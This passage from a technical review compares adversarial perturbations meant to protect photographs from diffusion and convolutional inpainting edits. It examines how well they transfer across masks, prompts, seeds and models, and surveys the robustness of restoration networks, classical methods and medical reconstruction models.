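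The likely reason is how each pipeline uses the encoded picture. An image-variation model uses it only as a starting point, adding noise to it and then denoising the result. An inpainter receives the encoded picture again at every step, so denoising cannot remove an encoding error. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* does not test this explanation, but it suggests that inpainters are generally harder to mislead because the main object stays in the picture and the edited area is limited. The CLIP scores are consistent with this, falling by at most 4.85 points in image variation and 1.36 in inpainting.

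The output of the layer just before the decoder depends on the encoder and on all the denoising, so a loss measured there is close to a loss on the finished picture. An attacker using this loss can exploit a weakness anywhere before that layer, so the strong result there doesn't show that the decoder is weak.

The study gives limited support to the methods that target attention. In image variation, attacking self-attention gave 14.91 decibels, a much smaller change than attacking the residual blocks. Attacking cross-attention gave 16.22, a smaller change than random noise caused. According to the paper, the prompt dominates the cross-attention blocks, so changing the picture has little effect there. AdvPaint and PromptFlare both target cross-attention, but they use different losses, and AdvPaint also targets self-attention. The study also used only 15 steps, compared with 200 to 800 for the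 other methods, and a longer attack may disrupt modules that a short one does not.

### What the failures look like

Disrupted inpainters often paint as if the known object were not there. On an image protected with DiffusionGuard, an inpainter that should have kept a dog and changed its surroundings drew a different dog. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* describes the same behaviour in Stable Diffusion 2 and in FLUX, a newer model that uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. With the paper's perturbation, both models either generated a new object from the prompt alone or produced unrealistic pictures. The evidence for this is a set of example pictures without scores.

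In other cases the two parts of the picture no longer belong together. An example from He and colleagues shows a realistic face beside a generated cartoon character. The mismatch becomes more obvious when the program pastes the original face back into the model's output. Choi and colleagues compared the output before and after this step, and found that the face was noisy and blurred like the rest of the image before pasting, but clean against a ruined background afterwards. Researchers normally show and score the pasted versions, so the published pictures hide part of the perturbation's effect on the model.

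In the remaining failures, the inpainter either leaves out something in the prompt, such as the wedding suits, or fills the region with noise and patterns that have no recognisable content.

### Worse fills and merely different ones

PSNR also counts a fill as disrupted when it is different but equally convincing, so a protective perturbation can score well and still fail to prevent a forgery. For example, a forger who wants a fake arrest scene can use any convincing police car, not just the one the model would have generated without the perturbation.

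Tests by Choi and colleagues show how far PSNR and the match with the prompt can diverge. The table gives the PSNR against the clean fill, then the CLIP score, for the mask used to compute the perturbations. The CLIP score without perturbation was 30.15.

| Budget | AdvDM | PhotoGuard | DiffusionGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 17.37; 30.10 | 15.00; 29.58 | 14.55; 28.68 |
| 6/255 | 15.83; 30.22 | 14.23; 29.35 | 13.63; 28.05 |
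| 8/255 | 14.89; 30.02 | 13.67; 28.76 | 13.12; 27.43 |
| 12/255 | 13.99; 30.19 | 13.19; 28.42 | 12.78; 27.15 |
| 16/255 | 13.62; 30.04 | 12.87; 27.89 | 12.60; 26.55 |

As AdvDM's budget grew, its fills moved steadily further from the clean ones but still matched their prompts just as well. AdvDM at 16/255 and DiffusionGuard at 6/255 changed the fill by the same amount as measured by PSNR (13.6 decibels), but only DiffusionGuard made the fill match its prompt noticeably less well. PSNR also understates the effect of raising DiffusionGuard's budget from 8/255 to 16/255, which lowered PSNR by only half a decibel but lowered the CLIP score by another 0.9.

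ImageReward, a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer, gave a similar ranking at 16/255: −1.365 without a perturbation, −1.438 for AdvDM, −1.537 for PhotoGuard and −1.807 for DiffusionGuard. *Anti-Inpainting* also measures how much the fill changed with PSNR and SSIM, and its quality with ImageReward.

PhotoGuard's results depend on the type of image. In He and colleagues' tests on animals and objects, its full-process attack raised FID to 106.57, compared with 64.62 for random noise. PIQE was 26.66, compared with 26.89 for noise, so quality did not fall by this measure. On portraits, the same attack raised PIQE from 25.80 to 32.36.

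In the DDD experiments, fills attacked with PhotoGuard matched their prompts better than clean fills did, with a CLIP score of 0.278 against 0.258 (on a scale 100 times smaller than in the tables above). A clean fill has to suit both the prompt and the known region, but if the perturbation stops the model from recognising the known region, it has only the prompt to follow. A model that predicts how attractive people find a picture still rated the PhotoGuard fills lower than the clean ones, at 5.59 against 5.81. DDD's fills scored lower than the clean fills on both measures, with 5.22 for attractiveness and a CLIP score of 0.244.

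Human judgements would be the best evidence of harm, but the two surveys asked people to compare one attack with another, not an attacked fill with a clean one. Son and colleagues showed 31 people fills from 20 attacked pictures, and in more than 90% of answers they rated PhotoGuard's fills as more natural and closer to the prompt than DDD's. Choi and colleagues collected 10,500 judgements on 2,100 edits, and people picked DiffusionGuard's fill as the worse of the pair about 17 percentage points more often than PhotoGuard's.

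## Does the attack survive a different mask, prompt or model?

Someone who perturbs a portrait to protect it has to do so before knowing which mask, prompt, random seed or model an editor will use. A perturbation computed for one combination therefore has to transfer to others. The mask is a special case because it determines which of the perturbed pixels reach the model.

### What goes wrong with a new mask

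In the earlier grey wall example, the missing pixel has the neighbours a = 110 and b = 100. The next pixel along is c = 90. An attacker who wants a brighter fill raises a by 8 and lowers b by 8, which moves the fill from 120 to 144. Pixel c has no effect on this fill, so the attacker leaves it unchanged.

Now suppose that the restorer's brush also covers a. The inpainter has to continue the line from c and b, so it fills the original missing pixel with 3b−2c. On the unperturbed wall this is still 120, but on the perturbed wall it is 3×92 − 2×90 = 96. The wider hole has erased the change to a, and the change to b now darkens the fill instead of brightening it. An attacker who had expected this hole would have raised b and lowered c, for a fill of 160. The attack still works for someone who wanted any wrong fill, though the error is 24 instead of the possible 40, but it fails for a targeted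 attacker who wanted a brighter fill, because the fill is now darker than the original 120.

PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard perturb only the region that they expect the editor to keep, usually a face. If the editor keeps less of the face, part of the perturbation is lost, and if the editor replaces the whole face, all of it is. If the editor keeps some hair and background along with the face, the model also receives unperturbed pixels.

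Editors also have a reason to keep very little of the original image. Choi and colleagues, who developed DiffusionGuard, edited one portrait with seven masks and the prompt "A man in the hospital". When the known region included some of the dark background, the model always continued it as a dark, empty hallway. When the known region contained only the head or less, the model produced varied walls, corridors and wards.

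### How much of the effect is lost?

To measure the loss, Choi and colleagues built the InpaintGuardBench benchmark from 32 celebrity portraits, five pictures of animals and five of objects. Each picture has ten prompts and five masks. They computed the perturbations using one mask drawn by a segmentation program. They drew the other four by hand around the same subject, with a circular brush or as simple shapes.

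The table shows PSNR against the clean fill and how far each perturbation lowered the CLIP score, which measures the match with the prompt. AdvDM perturbs the whole picture without using the mask. The perturbation budget is 16/255 throughout.

| Perturbation | Original mask: PSNR | Original mask: fall in CLIP score | New masks: PSNR | New masks: fall in CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 12.87 | 2.26 | 14.53 | 0.42 |
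| DiffusionGuard | 12.60 | 3.60 | 13.19 | 1.67 |
| AdvDM | 13.62 | 0.11 | 13.37 | −0.25 |

With the new masks, PhotoGuard's effect on how well the fills matched the prompt fell by about four fifths, and DiffusionGuard's by a little over half. AdvDM's fills differed from the clean ones as much as before, but they matched the prompt slightly better than the clean fills did, so AdvDM didn't stop the edit.

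Making PhotoGuard stronger did not help it with new masks. As its computing time rose from 6 to 90 seconds, the CLIP score fell from 29.36 to 27.89 with the original mask but stayed at 30.3 with new masks. Raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 had the same result. The fills for new masks moved further from the clean ones (from 17.59 to 14.53 decibels) but matched their prompts just as well. The extra steps and budget evidently went into disrupting the one known region. A larger budget did help DiffusionGuard, whose score on new masks fell from 29.92 to 29.05.

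### Computing the perturbation over many masks

The usual remedy is to vary the mask during the computation. With y_m(δ) for the model's output when the mask is m, the untargeted problem becomes

maximise the average over many masks m of ‖m⊙(y_m(δ) − y_m(0))‖², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Each PGD step uses one randomly drawn mask, and hundreds of steps together approximate the average over masks. Khachaturov and colleagues took this idea from research on objects designed to fool a classifier from many angles and in different light.

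Optimizing the attack for the average over several masks can weaken it on a particular mask. If the narrow and the wide hole in the grey wall are equally likely, the attacker gets the brightest fills on average by raising a and b and lowering c. The fill in the wide hole then reaches the full brightness of 160, but the fill in the narrow one reaches only 128 instead of 144, because the two holes require opposite changes to b.

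In the version of markpainting for unknown masks, the attacker generates a set of random rectangles, each covering between 1% and 10% of the picture. In each of the 1,500 iterations, the algorithm picks one rectangle as the hole and takes a signed step of ε/30 outside it. It also multiplies the step by random numbers between 0 and 1, which Khachaturov and colleagues found helps with masks not used in the computation. Because the rectangles are small, most pixels are visible in most iterations.

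The tests used fixed masks covering 2.5%, 5% and 10% of the picture. The paper reports that success depended heavily on the network and the picture, and leaves the reasons to later work. All the test masks were within the range of sizes used to compute the perturbation, so the experiment doesn't cover the case where someone keeps a face and replaces everything else.

DiffusionGuard is designed for that case. Before each PGD step, it generates a new mask from the outline of the face:

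1. Trace the outline as a series of points.
2. Move each point by a random amount, smoothing the amounts so that neighbouring points move together.
3. Return any point that has left the original outline to the nearest place on it.
4. Treat the area inside the new outline as the known region and everything else as the hole.

The known region can therefore shrink but never grow. Choi and colleagues report that this variation made little difference with the original mask and improved every measure with new masks. They also tried enlarging masks until the known region was on average 26% bigger than the original. DiffusionGuard's fills still matched their prompts least well, with a CLIP score of 27.86 against 28.20 to 28.64 for four other methods. (The column headings in the published table appear to be out of order, so these figures assume the order that fits the values.) The scores differ by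 less than one point, and without a score for unprotected pictures it isn't clear how much protection any of the methods gave.

The same researchers tested whether a perturbation would protect better against local edits if its parts worked independently. For one portrait, they computed separate perturbations for the eyes and forehead, the rest of the face, and the neck, then merged them. When an editor replaced only the eyes, mouth or neck, the merged perturbation changed the fill about one decibel less than the ordinary one. It did better against replacement of the whole background, but a test on one portrait is inconclusive.

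AdvPaint perturbs an object and its surroundings separately. It uses a segmentation program to draw a box around the object, enlarges the box by a factor of 1.2 in each direction, and computes the perturbation in 250 steps for the inside and another 250 for the outside. Enlarging the box allows for masks that are somewhat looser than the object.

Jeon and colleagues compared this with a single perturbation computed over the whole picture, using FID between the original and edited pictures. When the editor replaced the surroundings, the split raised FID from 191 to 219 for masks that followed the object's outline and from 266 to 304 for box-shaped masks. When the editor replaced the object, FID rose less, from 346 to 348 for outline masks and from 272 to 290 for box-shaped masks. Part of the improvement may come from extra computation, because the split version runs its steps twice.

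They also shifted masks at random on 25 pictures, so that some crossed the edge of the enlarged box. For edits that replaced the object, FID was 293 with masks that crossed the edge and 295 with masks that stayed inside. For edits that replaced the surroundings, it was 258 with masks that crossed and 225 with masks that stayed inside, so crossing the edge seemed to make the disruption worse. But a shifted mask may cut through the object and spoil the edit by itself, so a fair comparison would need the same shifted masks on unprotected pictures.

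*Anti-Inpainting* (2025) grows or shrinks the mask by a random number of pixels before each step. It argues that DiffusionGuard's irregular outlines can stop the mask from representing the same object. It uses a budget of 16/255 and 800 steps, and its loss covers features from every level of the U-Net.

On InpaintGuardBench, with hand-drawn masks that no method had used to compute its perturbations, Anti-Inpainting changed the fills most. Its fills scored 12.88 decibels against the clean ones, compared with 14.39 for DDD, 14.80 for DiffusionGuard and 16.52 for PhotoGuard (a lower score means a larger change). Anti-Inpainting also did most to make the face in the edited picture unrecognisable to face-recognition software. However, DiffusionGuard's fills were less appealing, with an ImageReward score of −0.578 compared with −0.473 for Anti-Inpainting.

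These margins need some caution. Choi and colleagues measured 13.19 decibels for DiffusionGuard with new masks on the same benchmark, 1.6 decibels less than *Anti-Inpainting* reports. That difference is almost as large as the gap between the two methods in the newer test.

### Moving to another model

To test transfer between models, Khachaturov and colleagues computed perturbations on the inpainter RN and gave the perturbed pictures to five other networks. They also computed perturbations on all six networks at once. The next table shows how much the squared distance from the fill to the target colour fell, as a percentage of the distance for an unperturbed picture. The networks use different pixel scales, and percentages correct for this, at least for the fills.

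| Network | Available training sets | Computed on RN, ε = 0.05 | Computed on RN, ε = 0.3 | Computed on all six, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN | Places2 | 48% | 83% | 39% |
| RFR | Paris street views, CelebA portraits | 7% | 28% | 21% |
| CRFILL | Places2, a set of prominent objects | 4% | 26% | 31% |
| EdgeConnect | Paris street views, CelebA, Places2 | 3% | 13% | 25% |
| Contextual attention | ImageNet | 2% | 7% | 6% |
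| GMCNN | CelebA-HQ portraits | 1% | 4% | −13% |

At a budget of 0.05, the perturbation reduced the squared distance by almost half on RN and by at most 7% on any other network. It moved the fills of RFR and EdgeConnect by about 0.055, roughly the size of the budget, while direct attacks moved them by 0.14 and 0.20, so most of the amplification disappeared. Even the small remaining effect may not be due to the optimisation, because random noise of the same strength would also have moved these fills somewhat, and no such comparison was made.

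The results also varied widely with the picture and the target colour. For RFR at a budget of 0.3, the average squared distance fell by 0.081, while the distances had a standard deviation of 0.072. An owner who has tested a few pictures therefore can't assume the next one will give similar results.

Khachaturov and colleagues suggest that perturbations transfer better between networks trained on the same photographs, because RN and CRFILL were both trained on Places2. The table gives little support for this, since RFR's output moved towards the target as much as CRFILL's did, and they list no Places2 version of RFR. They also transferred perturbations between copies of EdgeConnect trained on three collections, and between two copies of RFR. These perturbations kept some of their effect, but how much varied greatly between combinations.

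The paper says in its abstract that markpainting transfers, so thieves will find protected watermarks difficult to remove, while its discussion says that markpainting can be made transferable but usually isn't. In one of its examples, a watermark perturbation computed on the contextual-attention network with a budget of 0.15 disrupts all the other models, but the averages in the table suggest that this was a favourable case.

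Including every likely model in the computation works better. With 500 steps, the joint perturbation did nearly as well on RFR, CRFILL and EdgeConnect as perturbations computed for each of them alone with 100 steps. It failed on GMCNN, where the pixels moved away from the target colour even though the combined loss, which also compares learned features, went down. The researchers did not test the perturbation on a seventh network left out of the computation, so the experiment shows that one picture can attack several known models, but not whether it would work on an unknown one.

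Researchers usually test transfer between diffusion inpainters by computing the perturbation on an early Stable Diffusion model and trying it on Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained from scratch. In tests by Choi and colleagues, the fills were about two decibels closer to the clean ones on 2.0 for both main methods. With the original mask, DiffusionGuard went from 12.60 to 14.97 decibels and PhotoGuard from 12.87 to 14.85.

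In Choi and colleagues' example pictures, DiffusionGuard still ruins edits on the second model, Stable Diffusion 2.0, while PhotoGuard lets them through. The average scores are much closer. With new masks, the CLIP scores were 29.96 for DiffusionGuard and 30.32 for PhotoGuard, and with the original mask they were 28.03 and 28.34. ImageReward separates the two somewhat more, at −1.395 and −1.234 with new masks. The paper gives no scores for unprotected pictures on this model, so it is impossible to calculate how much of either protection survived.

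*Anti-Inpainting* reports hardly any loss between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0. Its own perturbation went from 12.88 to 13.36 decibels, and DiffusionGuard's went from 14.80 to 14.50. DiffusionGuard's slight apparent improvement on a model it was not computed for more likely reflects a difference in how the two models react to any change in the input than a real gain. Scores for random noise on both models would test this.

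In the same experiments, as the mask varied more, the effect on the second model grew steadily, while the effect on the first model weakened before it grew. Varying the mask may therefore also keep a perturbation from depending too closely on one model's weights.

The two versions of Stable Diffusion share an architecture and both date from 2022, so transferring an attack between them is a fairly easy test. *Universal Image Immunization* offers only example pictures for FLUX, which has a different design. Choi and colleagues say that closed models such as DALL-E 3 need further investigation. The owner of a photograph may not know which version of such a model an editor will use.

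### Prompts and samplers

Prompts appear to be less of an obstacle than masks. Choi and colleagues computed every perturbation with an empty prompt, so when DiffusionGuard lowered the CLIP score by 3.60 points with the original mask, it did so on prompts it had not seen. They did not also compute perturbations for the test prompts, which would have shown how much knowing the prompt helps. The ten prompts are also much alike, since nearly all ask for a new setting, activity or costume.

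The editor can also change the sampler, the procedure that sets how much noise to remove at each step. This could matter for DiffusionGuard, which attacks only the first step, because another sampler may start from a slightly different noise level. With the standard sampler and the original mask, however, its CLIP score stayed between 26.25 and 26.68 when the number of steps changed from 25 to 75.

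With another sampler, DPM-Solver, the score fell to 23.61. AdvDM's score also fell, from 30.04 to 25.75, although AdvDM had barely affected the match with the prompt before. The new sampler probably produced fills that matched their prompts less well even without a perturbation, so the lower score may not mean the attack was stronger.

### Trying again with another seed

An editor who dislikes a fill can rerun the diffusion inpainter with a new seed. If a perturbation spoils nine fills out of ten and the attempts are independent, the editor has a 41% chance of at least one good fill in five attempts and an 88% chance in 20, which an average over single attempts doesn't show.

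*Anti-Inpainting* tries to make the perturbation work for as many seeds as possible. Like DDD, it averages the U-Net's internal features for the clean photograph over many samples of noise. It also records how far the features typically are from that average. During the attack, it draws new noise at each step and measures how far the perturbed photograph's features are from the clean average. If they are already far enough away, it discards that noise and draws again, up to a set number of times. This concentrates the optimisation on noise for which the perturbation isn't yet working.

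To imitate a persistent editor, the study repeated each edit five times on InpaintGuardBench and 20 times on CelebA-HQ portraits, and kept the most successful result. The table gives PSNR against the clean fill, so a higher value means less disruption.

| Perturbation | InpaintGuardBench: one seed | Best of 5 | CelebA-HQ: one seed | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 16.52 | 19.96 | 17.87 | 20.58 |
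| DiffusionGuard | 14.80 | 17.97 | 15.87 | 18.24 |
| DDD | 14.39 | 21.75 | 15.78 | 17.51 |
| Anti-Inpainting | 12.88 | 17.67 | 14.70 | 15.62 |

On InpaintGuardBench, five attempts removed most of Anti-Inpainting's lead over DiffusionGuard, and DDD fell from second best to worst of the four. On CelebA-HQ, 20 attempts raised DDD's score by only 1.73 decibels and Anti-Inpainting's by 0.92. Oddly, four times as many attempts did much less damage to the protection, and the study doesn't explain why.

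It also does not state how it chose the most successful of the 20 fills. On InpaintGuardBench, the chosen fills had lower ImageReward scores than the single-seed fills for every method, and DiffusionGuard's score fell from −0.578 to −1.076. The selection therefore seems to have favoured something other than convincing pictures, perhaps similarity to the clean fill. A forger would keep the most believable fill, whether or not it resembled the clean one. Choi and colleagues fixed the seed for each edit, as did He and colleagues in their tests of Structure Disruption, so their scores only measure protection against an editor who tries once.

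## Which kinds of model are most exposed?

A ranking of models would help someone choose an inpainter for the street photograph or predict which editors a portrait's protection will work against. The 2021 markpainting tests come closest to providing one for inpainting, because Khachaturov and colleagues attacked six networks with the same photographs, holes, target colours and budgets.

### Six convolutional inpainters

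They computed separate perturbations for each network and measured how much these reduced the loss between the fill and the target colour. The table also shows how much a typical pixel of the fill differed from the clean fill, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures for CRFILL, GMCNN and contextual attention are based on the assumption that these networks use pixel values from −1 to 1.

| Network | Fall in loss to target, ε = 0.05 | Fall in loss to target, ε = 0.3 | Change from clean fill, ε = 0.05 | Change from clean fill, ε = 0.3 |
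|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN | 57% | 86% | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| CRFILL | 36% | 80% | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| EdgeConnect | 49% | 79% | 0.20 | 0.3 |
| RFR | 28% | 67% | 0.14 | 0.3 |
| Contextual attention | 17% | 38% | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| GMCNN | 20% | 26% | 0.42 | 0.5 |

The exact order is uncertain because of an oddity in the published losses. The loss between a network's unperturbed fill and its clean fill should be zero, since the two are the same. It is 0.001 for RN, EdgeConnect and RFR, but about 0.18 for CRFILL, contextual attention and GMCNN. If the loss to the target includes the same offset, the percentages for these three networks understate how far the attack steered them. Subtracting the offset puts CRFILL first. It also raises contextual attention to 50% and GMCNN to 35%, but those two still rank last.

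The squared distance to the target ranks the models in the same order as the corrected losses. At a budget of 0.3, it fell by 95% for CRFILL, 83% for RN, 70% for EdgeConnect, 62% for RFR and 35% for contextual attention, but rose by 28% for GMCNN.

GMCNN was the hardest of the six models to steer towards a plain colour, but its output was the easiest to disrupt. A budget of 0.05 changed a typical pixel of its fill by 0.42, at least eight times the budget. GMCNN therefore poses the greatest risk of a ruined picture, while CRFILL and RN pose a greater risk of letting an attacker choose the content. Contextual attention was comparatively resistant to both. The ranking might be different under an untargeted attack.

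### Newer networks or more familiar pictures?

Khachaturov and colleagues conclude that markpainting works significantly better on more advanced inpainters. They compare the 38% reduction for contextual attention, which they call weak, with 78% for EdgeConnect.

The dates fit this only loosely. The two networks from 2018, contextual attention and GMCNN, were the hardest to steer, but EdgeConnect, from 2019, was easier to steer than RFR, from 2020. The accuracy of the clean fills does not support the claim either. After correction for pixel scale, their average squared error against the original photographs is between 0.025 and 0.031 for all six networks. Contextual attention (0.028) has nearly the same error as CRFILL (0.027), although the attack steered CRFILL about twice as far. Accuracy is a poor guide to realism, so a viewer test might separate the networks better.

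Training data explain the ranking at least as well. The test photographs came from Places2, and only the top three networks (RN, CRFILL and EdgeConnect) have versions trained on that collection. GMCNN, at the bottom, was trained only on celebrity portraits. Khachaturov and colleagues used ready-made networks, so age, design and training data vary together.

They also noticed that networks trained on portraits were easier to fool into painting faces. In one demonstration, they masked Vladimir Putin's face in a photograph and perturbed the rest with a budget of 0.1. All six inpainters, including GMCNN, then painted a recognisable face resembling Barack Obama's. GMCNN's low rank for plain colours may therefore be a poor predictor of how well an attacker could steer it towards a face.

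Contextual attention might be resistant partly because it rebuilds the fill from patches of the known region, and few photographs contain patches of pure red, green or blue. CRFILL weakens this explanation, because it is also trained to reuse content from the known region, though without an attention layer, and it was among the easiest to steer. Removing the attention layer from one network and changing nothing else would test the explanation.

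### How much the model has to supply

All six networks are convolutional, so most evidence about other families of model comes from other restoration tasks. For the 16 networks and five tasks in *Deep Image Destruction*, none of them inpainting, Choi and colleagues calculated a vulnerability index:

VI = Q_in / Q_out

Q_in is the PSNR between the original and perturbed inputs, and Q_out is the PSNR between the corresponding outputs. If an attacker moves every input value by 8/255, Q_in is 30 decibels. If the output changes by the same amount, Q_out is also 30 and the index is 1. If Q_out falls to 15, the index is 2.

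The index is convenient but crude because it divides one logarithm by another, so the same value can correspond to different increases in error. Scores of 30 and 15 decibels give an index of 2, and the output error is 5.6 times the input error. Scores of 40 and 20 decibels also give an index of 2, but the output error is 10 times the input error.

Only the denoising networks resisted the gradient attack; their index stayed near 1. According to Choi and colleagues, a denoiser learns to remove whatever doesn't belong to the picture, including the perturbation, while the other networks have to add something the input lacks, such as colour or fine detail, and amplify the perturbation in the process.

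By this reasoning, inpainters should be among the vulnerable models, because they have to generate everything inside the hole. The markpainting results are consistent with this. If every visible value moved by the full budget of 0.05, the index would be 1.4 for RFR, 1.8 for EdgeConnect and 2.0 for RN, and it would be higher if some values moved less. However, these figures compare the known region with the hole, so they don't rank inpainting against the five other tasks.

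Denoisers are not always safe. In *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack*, Ning, Sun and colleagues (2023) attacked pictures that already contained random noise, using a budget of 0.012 (about 3/255) and five steps. DnCNN, which handles noise of a known strength, lost 0.9 decibels, while DnCNN-B, its "blind" version for noise of unknown strength, lost 4.5. DnCNN-B's typical error rose from about 8/255 to 13/255, so the perturbation must have changed the output by at least 5/255, more than it changed any input value.

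A second blind denoiser lost 3.8 decibels, and a second non-blind one lost 0.9. These results fit the ambiguity explanation, since a blind denoiser must also estimate the noise level. But they conflict with the index near 1 that Choi and colleagues found for all three of their DnCNN networks, two of which handled a range of noise levels. The starting picture may matter here, because Ning and colleagues found that perturbing a clean picture instead of a noisy one had little effect.

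### Training with an adversarial loss

The clearest comparison in *Deep Image Destruction* is between SRResNet and SRGAN, two super-resolution networks with the same structure. SRGAN's training adds an adversarial loss, and its output deteriorated more under the same attack. DeepDeblur and the CycleGAN translation networks also use adversarial losses and had relatively high indices, but they perform different tasks, so their scores can't isolate the effect of training.

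The SRGAN result is consistent with the realism theorem, and both suggest that an inpainter trained only on pixel error would resist adversarial perturbations better than LaMa or EdgeConnect. The same comparison on inpainting models would be more direct evidence.

The training images also affect how vulnerable a model is. Choi and colleagues attacked three CycleGAN networks with identical structures and training methods, and found that the apple-to-orange network was the least vulnerable and the horse-to-zebra network the most. They explain that the apple-to-orange network only has to find red areas and recolour them, whereas networks that handle complex textures have more for an attacker to exploit. Two inpainters with the same structure could differ in the same way if they were trained on different photographs.

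Even the ranking of tasks depends on the measure. Choi and colleagues found the translation networks more vulnerable than the super-resolution networks when they calculated the index from PSNR, but less vulnerable when they used SSIM. The attack changed the translation networks' outputs more in total, but mostly by altering textures, which viewers find less annoying than the noise-like distortion in the super-resolution outputs.

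### Transformers

Some studies of image classifiers have found transformers more robust than convolutional networks. *On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration* (Agnihotri, Gandikota and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the same holds for restoration, using attacks on networks that remove blur from photographs. Restormer is a transformer, Baseline simplifies its design, and NAFNet simplifies Baseline further. The next table gives PSNR against the sharp photograph, with a budget of 8/255 and PGD steps of 0.01.

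| Network | No attack | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | Loss after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restormer | 31.99 | 11.41 | 9.04 | 7.58 | 24.4 |
| Baseline | 32.48 | 10.15 | 8.71 | 7.85 | 24.6 |
| NAFNet | 32.87 | 10.27 | 8.66 | 5.95 | 26.9 |

All three networks failed completely. After 20 steps, the typical error in Restormer's output had grown from 0.025 to 0.42, leaving little of the photograph intact. Restormer and Baseline produced ripples around edges, while NAFNet produced grids and mixed-up colours. Restormer did better than the other two after five steps but not after 20, so being a transformer gave it no useful protection.

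It isn't clear which of these networks count as transformers. Agnihotri and colleagues describe all three as transformer-based, but *Beware of Aliases* (2024), a later study of deblurring and rain removal, classifies NAFNet as convolutional. If NAFNet is convolutional, the table shows a transformer losing 2.5 decibels less than a convolutional network, which is a small difference given that both output images are ruined.

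Changing the activation function, the simple formula a network applies to values between its layers, was a much smaller design change but had a larger effect. Agnihotri and colleagues also built a network whose design falls between Baseline and NAFNet, in two versions that differ only in this function. With GELU, a smooth curve, the attacked output scored 5.72 decibels after 20 steps. With ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner, it scored 10.29. ReLU may have made the network sturdier, but it may also have made the attack weaker, because smooth functions give PGD more useful gradients.

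The ranking also changed with the strength of the attack, so testing only one setting could have been misleading. CosPGD is a variant of PGD that concentrates on the pixels it has damaged least. With a budget of 2/255 and one step of CosPGD, the GELU version did best of four networks, at 25.1 decibels. After three steps it was the worst, at 10.4, while the ReLU version still scored 21.0. NAFNet did better than Baseline in this weak test but worse under 20 steps of PGD with the larger budget.

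These results provide little evidence about MAT, the main transformer for inpainting. Restormer's attention compares channels, the different kinds of feature that a network computes, while MAT's connects distant places in the picture, which is how content from the known region gets into the hole. A deblurring network also receives a degraded version of every pixel it has to restore, while MAT receives nothing from inside the hole.

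### Classical methods

Ning and colleagues report that BM3D, a denoising method from 2007 that finds similar patches in a picture and filters them together, resists adversarial attack. They gave it two pictures perturbed to mislead DnCNN, and its output was only 0.06 and 0.22 decibels worse than for ordinary noisy pictures.

However, they never computed a perturbation for BM3D itself, and their other results show that this can matter a lot. DnCNN-B, the least robust network in the study, would have looked fairly robust if tested only on perturbations computed for DnCNN, where it lost an average of 0.7 decibels. It lost 4.5 decibels on perturbations computed for DnCNN-B itself.

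Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, avoided this problem by attacking each method separately. They reconstructed 10 knee scans from incomplete MRI measurements with two trained networks (U-Net and VarNet), an untrained network fitted to each scan, and a classical method that assumes the image can be represented with relatively few wavelets. Each method was vulnerable to perturbations computed for it, but those computed for U-Net had a fairly mild effect on the classical method, and vice versa.

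The researchers decline to rank the four methods, although the error curves differ. PGD may find the worst perturbation for one method and miss it for another, making the second look more robust than it is.

Work on CT scans favours classical methods more clearly. Gandikota, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery*, attacked six methods directly on 100 chest scans, with 20 steps and a budget of 1% of the measurement's intensity range. Filtered back projection and total variation are classical methods, and the other four use neural networks. The last column gives the largest ratio of output change to input change across a wider set of attacks, with budgets of up to 5%. Because the inputs and outputs are different quantities, these ratios are meaningful only for comparing methods.

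| Method | PSNR, no attack | PSNR, attacked | Loss | Largest amplification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered back projection | 30.37 | 25.18 | 5.2 | 15 |
| Total variation | 31.62 | 25.20 | 6.4 | 17 |
| Learned gradient descent | 34.55 | 21.14 | 13.4 | 30 |
| iRadonMap | 33.94 | 17.98 | 16.0 | 44 |
| FBP-Unet | 35.47 | 18.39 | 17.1 | 47 |
| Learned primal-dual | 35.73 | 9.47 | 26.3 | 143 |

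The classical methods scored lowest on clean measurements and highest on perturbed ones, so their lower starting scores don't fully explain their smaller losses. Learned primal-dual went from producing the best images to producing the worst. All the networks had trained on noisy measurements, which Genzel and colleagues had suggested would make networks stable.

The damaged CT images still agreed fairly well with the measurements. At a budget of 5%, learned primal-dual's images scored 0.36 decibels against the true scans. Gandikota and colleagues also simulated the measurements those images would produce, which scored 28.7 decibels against the measurements the network had received. Most of the error was therefore in details that the measurements do not determine. Inpainting is an extreme case, because any fill agrees perfectly with the visible pixels.

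The classical methods lost their advantage when the attack aimed at one small region. Gandikota and colleagues used a lung nodule classifier to design perturbations that would change how a single nodule looked. The perturbations almost always reversed the classifier's output, for classical methods as well as networks, and hardly changed the rest of the scan. An attack on an inpainter also aims at one region, so this test is the more relevant of the two.

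The medical studies still don't support a general ranking. According to Heckel and colleagues, there was no conclusive evidence in 2024 that deep networks are more sensitive than classical methods to worst-case perturbations in MRI. Buğday, Saeys and Peck think that the literature leans towards classical methods being more stable, but that researchers have not reached a consensus (*Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, 2026).

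Their own experiment shows how hard it is to rank even two networks. They computed tiny perturbations that made U-Net and VarNet add a short white line to the middle of a scan, to represent a false sign of disease. On knee scans recorded with several coils, VarNet's output changed less than U-Net's by PSNR (31.7 against 28.5 decibels) but more by normalised error (0.42 against 0.23).

### Diffusion models

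*On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) compares a diffusion model with two other networks, i-RIM and ResUnet++, on 108 brain scans. Han and colleagues computed perturbations for i-RIM and ResUnet++ and gave the perturbed measurements to all three models. A perturbation computed for ResUnet++, at 1% of the measurement's total size, made the diffusion model distort the grey matter in its reconstructed image. Stronger perturbations left a grainy pattern that resembled ordinary noise, and Han and colleagues warn that doctors may find this harder to recognise as an error.

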